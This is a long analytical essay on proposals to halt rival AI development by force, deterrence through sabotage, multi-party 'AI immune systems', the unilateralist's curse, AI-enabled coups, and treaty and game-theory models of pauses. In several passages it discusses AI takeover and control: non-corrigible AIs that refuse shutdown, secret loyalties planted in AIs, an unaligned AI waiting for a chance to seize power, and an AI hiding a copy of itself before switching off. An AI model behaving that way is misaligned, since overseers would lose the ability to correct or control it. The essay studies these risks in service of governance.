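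Past cases give some support to both views. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. The United States and Israel did sabotage Iran's nuclear programme with a cyberattack, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

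Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three dangers of a race, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. They give several reasons why governments might not attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they add that a government might take the risk if a rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves at great speed, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

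A government could quickly change its mind about attacking a rival. Suppose it thinks an attack has a 20% chance of starting a ruinous war, and that such a war would be as bad as letting the rival dominate the world. If the attack is otherwise certain to work, the government gains from attacking once it puts the chance of domination above 20%. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold is about 33%. A government that puts the chance of domination at 5% won't attack in either case, but it may if a spy's report raises its estimate to 40%.

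### When threats deter and when they hasten an attack

The threat of sabotage keeps the peace best when no state has to hurry. Barnett and Scher say this depends on how much states can see of each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long the "breakout time" is, meaning the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the level that others will tolerate.

Suppose breakout takes a year, and a rival needs four months to notice it and two more to disable the project. The rival can wait for good evidence, and anyone thinking of a breakout should expect to fail. If faster AI research cuts the breakout time to three months, the rival will be too late unless it acts on suspicion. It might then attack a data centre that was only running chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections partly to prevent such mistakes.

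Better security can also make the situation more dangerous. If AIs find and fix the weaknesses in a project's software, rivals lose the option of sabotaging it by hacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles. A state that expects to lose its ability to sabotage a project next year has a reason to sabotage it this year. A team planning a pivotal act would want strong security to protect its model from thieves, but stronger security might make an attack more likely.

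Reassurance might help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not trample them even if AI allowed it to. They would need only enough confidence to see a preventive war as the worse choice. Such reassurance is unusually difficult for a team that does intend to shut down everyone else's projects. It could promise to interfere only with dangerous AI and to obey the same limits itself, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had a decisive advantage.

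### Finding every project

Even if the halt succeeds, the AI must then enforce it everywhere. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, but he concludes that no single actor should attempt a strong one. He would prefer many states and companies to build different parts of a defence. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running an out-of-control AI.

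In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he used the example of burning GPUs because it makes plain how frightening such measures are. Critch had asked readers to set aside the details, since he only wanted to show that many actors could share the work. If they all took part willingly, the result would be closer to a treaty than a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's questions are harder to avoid when one AI imposes the halt. For example, if a device in the United States detects a forbidden AI in China, destroying it could look like an act of war, and the detection could be a false alarm.

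Another commenter doubted that the monitors could be secure. People can build a machine that plays perfect noughts and crosses and make it impossible to hack without physical access. But a machine that recognises dangerous AI has to process huge amounts of untrusted data, and its makers have to keep updating it. That probably makes it complicated enough for a much smarter AI to hack.

Dangerous projects would also become harder to detect over time. Training the strongest AIs now takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, it will need only about 100 after ten years. If the requirement halves every three years, the same drop will take thirty years,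 giving the enforcers more time.

Yudkowsky thinks a lasting halt would require hardware and software progress to stop completely worldwide. Chip factories are large and few, but a better algorithm can come from one person with a notebook, so a permanent halt would have to suppress people as well as machines. The same problem limits MAIM, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect to slow AI down for a while but not to stop it for good.

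Existing AIs are another difficulty. If some of them can do AI research by themselves, a small group with a few chips might use them to make rapid progress. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones. It would be hard to prove that no one had kept a copy, and nobody can recall an open model that people have downloaded.

### Lasting as long as the wait

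Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of research before anyone could safely resume development. If enforcement has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, it can't fail more often than about once in a thousand years. Few human institutions have lasted that long without a serious failure. A small breach might not matter if the enforcers found it in time, but they would have less and less time to do so as the hardware requirement fell.

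An AI given the job wouldn't tire, retire or take bribes. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) considers several extreme measures that a lasting defence might need, including forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI and relying on friendly AIs that are not corrigible, meaning that they don't let people correct them or shut them down. A thief, a corrupt official or a new government couldn't switch off such an AI, but neither could its makers if they discovered a mistake in its goals. If it were powerful enough to hold back every state, starting it would almost be the irreversible launch that the wait was supposed to prepare for.

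## What are the objections to planning to seize control?

Andrew Critch's main objection, published in 2022, is that preparing to halt all other AI projects does harm even if the halt never happens. A company that wanted to do this would have to prepare for years. It would need people willing to help, the means to do it, and an AI strong enough to use them.

Critch is talking about plans to shut down other projects by force. He counts as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. That covers hacking competitors and wiping their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, and flooding the media with machine-written campaigns against them. It also covers showing them a frightening new weapon and telling them to close down "or else".

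### The harm that comes before the act

A company planning to seize control has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice the hostility and stop cooperating. He also expects the employees to turn on each other. As the company grows, they know each other less well, some leave for competitors, and a newcomer with ordinary opinions starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the chief executive has reason to worry, because an employee who would break into another company for the greater good might also leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer.

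If the company got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the company down. They would have little time to check whether the AI was safe, just when a mistake would matter most. Competitors who heard of the plan from former employees would be frightened, partly for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They would then try harder to finish first and would take more risks.

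These are predictions about human behaviour, and Critch has no example of a company that tried. He thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not hold this philosophy. But he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed AI companies should shut each other down by force, and others who joked about melting chip factories. He wanted the jokes to stop because competitors can't tell which ones are serious.

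The plan could do more harm than good even if the halt would work. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being first, and a successful halt would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. The plan then lowers the overall risk by four percentage points. But if the company isn't first, it has still frightened its competitors. If their fear raises the risk from 40% to 45% in those 80% of cases, the overall risk rises by four percentage points, which cancels the benefit.

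However, a company's competitors may still fear it even if it renounces the plan. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first group to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky, because the alternative is to let AGIs spread until somebody attacks. Competitors who find this convincing will fear whoever is in the lead, whatever the leader has promised. Critch's argument is therefore stronger as a reason not to make competitors more afraid than as evidence that they would otherwise feel safe.

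One reader of Critch's second essay thought the company's original attitude would hardly matter, because an aligned AI would talk the company out of a bad halt or into a good one. But most of the harms Critch describes come before such an AI exists. A limited AI might also be able to disable data centres without being able to judge whether it should, and a company that had planned a halt for ten years might not listen to its AI.

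### Who should do the stopping?

Critch accepts most of the usual case for a halt. But he says that if dangerous projects continued, the world would have allowed them, not just the first company to build a safe AGI. He therefore sees no reason why that company must destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch suggests that the company use evidence instead. Before it has an AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch doesn't want to leave everything to governments, but he thinks they can act on such evidence without one company making all the decisions.

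Critch agrees that humanity should have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly. He thinks devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse would be much better than bombs. But he rejects a second idea that people tend to confuse with the first, which is that AI companies should plan to build such tools. Similarly, most people would want somebody to be able to shut down a failing nuclear power station, but they wouldn't give the switch to a rival electricity company.

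MIRI has since moved towards the first idea. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world should build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop the most advanced AI development and verify that it had stopped. He added that the political will to use it didn't yet exist.

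John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Critch was far too hopeful about governments. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it, despite proposed rules and alarming demonstrations. Yet banning it should be easier than banning AI, because everybody knows what a plague looks like and much less money is at stake. Wentworth asked why a demonstration by an AI company would have more effect.

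Another commenter replied that an AI able to overthrow a government would threaten states more directly than dangerous viruses do. That may be right, but COVID-19 greatly strained the politics and economies of the United States and China. A further reply was that nobody in 1945 could have said exactly how governments would avoid a nuclear war, yet they have so far. This fairly answers the demand for an exact prediction, but it gives little reason to expect success with AI.

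The record since then has also been discouraging. In March 2023, many researchers and other well-known people signed an open letter asking companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that no such pause followed. This shows that a public appeal can fail even with eminent signatories, but it is weak evidence against Critch because the letter gave outsiders a warning, not a demonstration.

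Wentworth's more important complaint is that Critch listed the problems with one plan without comparing it with the other. Wentworth agreed that planning a forcible halt would make enemies, but thought it was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than getting all the major governments to act together. After melting the world's GPUs, however, the company would have to stop governments from rebuilding the factories, which means becoming something close to a world government. Wentworth's estimate is hard to accept if that counts as part of the plan.

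The exchange establishes that the first company to build a safe AGI isn't logically required to stop the others, but not that anyone else would. People who are pessimistic about governments can accept everything Critch says about the harm hostile plans do and still think a hostile plan is the best one available.

### Many institutions instead of one

Critch's second essay proposes an alternative, the pivotal process, in which many institutions each bring about part of a change that puts humanity on a safer path. He calls the change itself a pivotal outcome. If one company, government or AI brings it about alone, that is a pivotal act.

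For the "AI immune system", one company might design the electromagnetic pulse devices, and various countries might then install them on their own territory. Nobody would need to change the whole world at once, and the companies involved wouldn't have to hire people who are comfortable attacking their competitors. Critch says coordinating so many institutions would be very difficult, and he doesn't predict that it will work, but he says it would still be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one of them.

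Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded mild only because Critch had not said how it would be enforced. He asked whether drones would kill political leaders who refused to take part, and who would control the drones. He recommended George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", which attacks the use of vague words to hide violence. He argued that until Critch was more specific, nobody could tell whether his proposal was any less frightening than burning GPUs.

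Yudkowsky is right that dividing up the work doesn't remove the need for force. If a country refuses to join, the others must tolerate its projects or stop them. But it still matters who controls the weapon. France would be less threatened by a device it had installed and could inspect than by the same device controlled by a company in California.

The immune system would also make mistakes. A security engineer who took part in the discussion thought the system's makers could protect most of it from hackers by isolating the central computer, encrypting messages and having people review every alarm. The engineer was more worried that nobody knows how to recognise an out-of-control AI. If the system watched ten million machines and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would raise ten false alarms a day. Making it less sensitive would mean missing more real dangers. A hospital that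 loses its computers by mistake can complain to its own government if that government runs the system, but it has much less recourse against a foreign company.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, defended pivotal acts on other grounds. He distinguished between an option that is less likely to *cause* a disaster and one that is less likely to be *followed* by a disaster. When American regulators blocked some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that bad tests would have done, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a company that refuses to attempt a pivotal act avoids any disaster the attempt would have caused, but somebody else's AI might still kill everyone.

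Bensinger was glad that Critch had proposed pivotal processes, but he worried that plans with many participants would be slow and that their complexity would hide their flaws. Above all, he didn't want people to make pivotal acts shameful to discuss. Even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one should want people to have thought carefully about it beforehand.

A critic in the same discussion put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same odds. They disagreed about how dangerous change happens. The critic thought that many small improvements could add up. Elsewhere, an opponent of the concept compared AI safety to a nuclear power station, where safety comes mostly from many layers of protection and very little from heroic firefighters. Bensinger expected AGI to arrive as a sudden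 and enormous change that would leave no time to build such layers.

Critch and Bensinger disagree less than they seem to. Researchers can study forcible halts without any company intending to carry one out, just as historians and officials can study coups. But a company that studies forcible halts in detail will look to outsiders much like a company planning one.

### Burnt chips can be replaced

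In *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do* (2025), Otto Barten objects that Yudkowsky's example of an AI burning GPUs concentrates on hardware and forgets about people. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and "foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.) Barten runs the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such dangers. He argues that people would want to replace the burnt GPUs, and would rebel if nobody had explained why they couldn't. The AI would therefore have to suppress humanity for as long as it wanted to prevent another superintelligence, and if it could do that, it would have no particular need to burn GPUs.

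Wentworth had conceded part of this in the discussion with Critch. He said that melting the GPUs wouldn't be a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making new ones. He suggested tiny machines that would keep destroying GPUs and be very hard to eradicate. A sceptic answered that engineers would build chips that the machines didn't recognise as GPUs. Somebody would then have to update the machines or make them intelligent enough to update themselves, which brings back the permanent authority that the machines were supposed to make unnecessary.

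Barten goes too far in claiming that lasting suppression is unavoidable. People accept many bans that they understand, such as the ban on buying enriched uranium. An AI could explain its reasons, leave ordinary computers alone and let people reopen the question on a fixed date. The halt in the three-step plan is also meant to end. But a fifty-year wait would last for the rest of most people's lives, and they might reasonably doubt that the restrictions were temporary. Barten's objection is strongest against a secret or unexplained halt, and much weaker against one that most people want.

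### An AI that switches itself off

Barten would rather have the superintelligence carry out a "gentle foom". It would demonstrate its abilities without hurting anyone, and would try hard not to break laws or damage property. It would explain that the next such AI might kill everybody and that governments could prevent this by regulating AI and hardware. Then it would switch itself off and let people decide. Barten thinks an AI that enforced any set of values would end up oppressing everyone who disagreed, so he doesn't want it to stay in charge even if its values are good.

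This would avoid the worst features of a forcible halt. Nobody would lose their property, and no government would have to take orders from a machine. Shutting down would also be better evidence of good intentions than anything the AI could say, because an AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to stay on. It wouldn't be conclusive evidence, since the AI could have hidden a copy of itself first.

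But people would still have to build and launch a superintelligence, and an unaligned one won't switch itself off. If its makers are 90% sure that it is aligned, the gentle foom starts with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the same as if they had let it take control. Unlike a takeover, a successful demonstration leaves people free, but the drawback for the makers is that this includes their rivals.

People could also draw the wrong lesson from the demonstration. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, suggested that if AIs conquered a country on somebody's orders and then handed over power as instructed, people might conclude that "alignment is working". A gentle foom could prompt the same reaction, because people would have just seen a superintelligence that was honest, harmless and willing to turn itself off, and some of them would want another.

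It would also prove that superintelligence is possible, which would encourage investors and generals who had doubted it. The makers would still have the program and the knowledge of how they built it, and spies would want both. If people chose to regulate AI, they would have to do it quickly and keep it up without the AI's help. One major country's refusal could restart the race. The AI could threaten to come back if that happened, but then people would be choosing under threat, which is what Barten wants to avoid.

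Barten is therefore right that consent is valuable, but his proposal doesn't secure the halt. It would work best if governments had already prepared to inspect data centres and were waiting for proof that they needed to. In that case, a much weaker AI might supply the proof, as Critch suggested, without anybody releasing a superintelligence.

### When the most optimistic team decides

A halt could also go wrong because the wrong people decide to attempt it, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which several people can each do something that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, the person most optimistic about the action decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but the person who did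 was Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected them to do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Suppose *N* teams could each carry out a forcible halt that would in fact do more harm than good, and each team has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one of the paper's examples, the true value of the act is −1, and each team's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Even if no team is selfish or biased, each has about a 16% chance of thinking the act is good. The chance that at least one team goes ahead is about 50% with four teams and about 82% with ten.

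Well-meaning teams can correct for this by demanding a larger expected benefit before they act. If good and bad acts are equally common, and most are of moderate size, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four teams should act only when its estimate is above about 1. For acts with a true value of −1 or +1, the chances that at least one of the four goes ahead are:

| True value of the act | Each team acts if its estimate is above 0 | Each team acts if its estimate is above 1 |
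|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmful) | 50% | 9% |
| +1 (beneficial) | over 99.9% | 94% |

A team loses little by being cautious here, because the act only needs one team to go ahead. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the problem is much worse for people who overlook their own fallibility than for people who allow for it. But a team that has spent years preparing to save the world may not be good at allowing for its own mistakes.

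Only one or two companies might have a large enough lead at any time, which would weaken the curse. The probabilities would also change if companies relied on the same faulty safety test, because they would all be wrong together. But a company can reconsider every month, and it only has to accept the idea once to act.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence and, if they still disagree, defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. They can do this without changing their minds. But a vote among only those able to act could be unfair. Teams that thought a forcible halt was a bad idea would never have developed the means to impose one, so most of the voters would be in favour. It would be fairer to include everyone, since the halt would affect everyone.

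Scientists have managed something like this before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. But the pause lasted less than a year, and nobody expected that breaking it would let them dominate the world.

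The unilateralist's curse also counts against Critch's alternative, because it applies when anyone can block a good idea. If a pivotal process needs ten countries to agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one does is 65%. People who build superintelligence also act unilaterally. A company that halts their work could say it is protecting everyone from the most optimistic developer in the world, though it would be using one team's unchecked judgement to overrule another's.

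*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without permission has usually benefited society. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they needed more people willing to act alone. Ellsberg's leak is also a poor model for a forcible halt, because he gave the public information and left the decision to them. That is closer to what Critch and Barten want AI companies to do.

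### How would anyone tell a rescue from a coup?

A company might announce one morning that its AI has disabled the world's largest data centres to save humanity, that nobody is in danger, and that the company will give up its power when the time is right. A company with good intentions and an aligned AI would say this, but so would a company that wanted to rule the world, or an unaligned AI using the company as cover. If all three are equally likely to make the announcement, it is no evidence of which one the public is dealing with. Somebody who thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that the company and its AI were trustworthy should still think so afterwards.

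Wentworth defended acting without permission by imagining a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. He thought anybody who had it should obviously release it, because the authorities would take a decade or more to approve it and many people would die in the meantime. We know the virus in this example is harmless, but in real life we would have only the word of the person releasing it, and we would probably want to stop them.

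Even if the AI is aligned, it may be aligned only with its owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that superintelligence could concentrate power to an extreme degree if someone succeeded in aligning it. Davidson and colleagues explain why this could happen even in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and these people can refuse. AI could remove that protection in several ways:

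- leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only them;
- developers could give AIs a secret loyalty that shows itself only after the government has put them to work;
- a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

A company that planned a forcible halt would need at least some of the same things. It would want an AI that obeyed the company's leaders and not the government, abilities nobody else had, and enough secrecy to keep others from sabotaging the project. Even if its employees sincerely believed they were preparing a rescue, they would have built most of what their leaders needed for a coup, and those leaders could change their minds or lose their jobs to people with other plans.

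Human and AI takeovers are also harder to separate than they look. Another comment in the discussion of the coups report points out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it with that power, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. This makes a takeover very easy for an AI that has been waiting for its chance. A company that carries out a halt faces the same problem, because it has just overpowered the soldiers, regulators and rival engineers who might have noticed that something was wrong with its AI.

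Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the AIs for secret loyalties, and share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions. These safeguards would make a surprise halt nearly impossible. An AI that refuses to help a small group overpower a government would also refuse a well-meaning group, and the institutions sharing a system would have to agree before anyone could use it against the rest. A company that wanted to be able to act alone would have to resist the safeguards or secretly evade them, and anyone who caught it doing so would have good reason to suspect a coup.

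## Could governments buy the same time by agreement?

Governments can already lawfully order every data centre on their territory to stop, whereas a company would need a decisive strategic advantage to force a halt. If enough governments gave that order together, nobody would have to build a dangerous AI to enforce it. Critch's pivotal processes were a loose version of this idea. Such an agreement is difficult because each government must believe the others have stopped, and keep believing it for as long as the halt lasts.

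### The agreement MIRI drafted

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its governing council. Other countries that joined would get security and access to AI for permitted uses, and reluctant ones might face sanctions. The team wants every country to take part. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

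Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much computation to train.

Better algorithms would make a fixed limit on computation less effective over time. The computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so after ten years a run at the legal limit could match one that used 59,000 times as much computation at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI. The team admits that banning research is normally a bad idea, but thinks this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.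 Interviews, whistleblowers and spies might well expose a large secret laboratory, but probably not Yudkowsky's one person with a notebook. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

People could keep using existing AIs, and companies could still make chips and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. Inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

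If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. That wording could cover sabotage and perhaps military strikes. A country that never signed could feel that two superpowers had carried out a pivotal act against it. But it would still be dealing with governments it could bargain with, rather than a company whose AI had just overpowered everyone.

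The team also concedes that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. It thinks the alternative is worse because, without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

The treaty has no fixed end date. Members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Members would also want controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to resume development. The team expects this to take "potentially decades". It thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

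Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a country that withdrew could start training almost at once. If members destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but the world would lose most of the AI it already uses. The treaty also assumes that no AI can yet do much AI research by itself. Once such systems exist, governments would have to control how people run these systems as well as how they train new ones. The team thought its proposal would have been technically sufficient in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer.

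### When would it pay to stop?

Critics of a moratorium say each country would do better to keep racing toward superintelligence, whatever the others did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that whether that is true depends on how much a country fears losing control of a superintelligence. In the paper's model, two countries choose whether to race or pause. Their choices also depend on how far ahead one of them is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain they are that anyone can build a superintelligence.

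Each country has two thresholds for how harmful a loss of control must be before it will pause. The cooperation threshold applies when its rival pauses too, and the unilateral break threshold applies when its rival is racing.

A simplified version with two equal countries shows how the thresholds work. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Each country that races creates an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both countries *C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A country that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects

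0.85 − 0.15*C*.

This is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 2.3. If the rival is already racing, joining in gives a country an even chance of winning but raises the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 28%. Staying out is better once *C* exceeds about 2.8.

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds":

- **Preemption:** below 2.3 in this example, both countries race, even if they know it may end in disaster.
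- **Trust:** between 2.3 and 2.8, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- **Safe Harmony:** above 2.8, both pause.
- **Subversion:** if one country is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Diplomacy matters most in the Trust world, where both countries want the same thing but each fears being cheated. Better communication wouldn't help in the Preemption world, because each country would race even if it were certain the other had stopped.

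In the model, a pause is more attractive when winning matters less and when countries are less sure that superintelligence is possible. This makes it hard to predict how further progress in AI would affect the chances of a pause. A striking new system might frighten governments into pausing, but it would also convince them that superintelligence is possible, which would make a pause less attractive.

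The researchers chose the 15% risk themselves. They cite a typical forecast of about 5% for human extinction, and surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. Neither source implies 15%. With a 5% risk, the thresholds in the simplified game rise to 9 and 9.5, so a government that thought catastrophe was five times as bad as winning was good would pause at 15% but race at 5%.

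A 5% risk is enough if extinction is far more than ten times as bad as winning is good, as many people would say it is, but governments act on what their leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. Polls can influence leaders, but they are weak evidence that any leader would give up a chance of dominating the world. Roussel and colleagues themselves see only limited room for a moratorium at present.

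### Why an agreement might run out of time

Even two governments that both want to stop need time to respond if one of them cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much they would have. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two countries, one of them six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs about 12 months to catch up instead of six. If its own research closes *a* units of the gap each month, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains, a gap of *G* takes

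*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months to close.

If both countries stop and the follower later resumes in secret, it will have been adding chips throughout the pause. Gan assumes that the follower's computing power doubles every six months, and that this roughly doubles its research speed each year. If the follower cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same while it waits.

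The shorter the catch-up time, the more inspections the leader needs. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspections, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. A country caught in time gets 1.0, because the race resumes. Cheating is therefore worth less than restraint once the chance of being caught in time exceeds about 32%. Both countries have to spend more on monitoring to maintain that chance as the catch-up time shrinks, and below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the main example, the catch-up time falls below that level after 18.9 months.

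| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, after which the planned restart at month 36 comes too soon for cheating to succeed |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| Responding to a violation takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
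| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't begin |

The last row suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would be harder if China closes the gap in chips. A follower with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, so the leader would have very little time to notice. Cheaper monitoring could still make an agreement possible.

A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that calculates carefully, but it offers little protection from one that overestimates its chances. A country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

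Gan presents these dates as illustrations and says there is no evidence on how much the two countries value survival and control. The result also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the same model, the leader would still be the first to build an AI that surpasses top human experts even if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full three years before restarting.

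The catch-up time falls as computing power grows. It would stop falling if both countries stopped adding chips as well as training new models. MIRI's treaty would track new chips but let factories keep making them, so after several decades there would be a huge stockpile for anyone who broke the agreement.

In Gan's model, a successful pause could greatly reduce the danger. If both countries race, there is an 80% chance of catastrophe. A one-year mutual pause lowers this to 27%, and a two-year pause to 7%. But these figures assume that the first country to build an AI better than top human experts can end the danger from the other country's project. If the other project continues, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%, almost as high as with no pause.

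### A limit on risk instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, would like an international agreement but thinks the United States could start by slowing its own companies. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests four ways to do this:

- stop companies from improving their best models for a while and make them use all their computing power to serve customers;
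- require them to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish;
- allow only AIs that are at least nine months old to help with AI research;
- limit the existential risk that each company may create, perhaps to 1% a month, with outside experts estimating the risk.

The project ranks the last option highest if regulators can do it well, because companies would have to slow down only when that made them safer. They could also stay within the limit by choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. However, nobody knows how to measure such a risk precisely, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

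One percent a month is also a very high risk. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30% after a year and 40% after 17 months. Even one company would have a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. The limit makes sense for a short period when the alternative is worse, but a wait of decades would need a much lower limit.

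*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator could promise to limit both risk and delay. The limit on delay matters because a rival would catch up if the delay were too long. In the main scenario, no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. In the paper's example, rapid development carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit on risk reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

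Gan treats safety research as building up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects every later model:

monthly risk = monthly risk without that knowledge × e^(−*S*).

Each time *S* grows by about 0.69, the risk halves. Without any safety knowledge, the most advanced AI in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If they used all the available computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17. They have 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the deadline allows another 12. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, they would need 34 months, and no schedule could keep both promises.

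Within the 30 months, companies need computing power to develop the AI as well as to do the safety research. Gan proposes that they do only safety research for the first year. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it equals half of what they started with. They can use that eighth to follow the original development schedule a year late, and put the rest into safety. Companies can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the scheme reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two.

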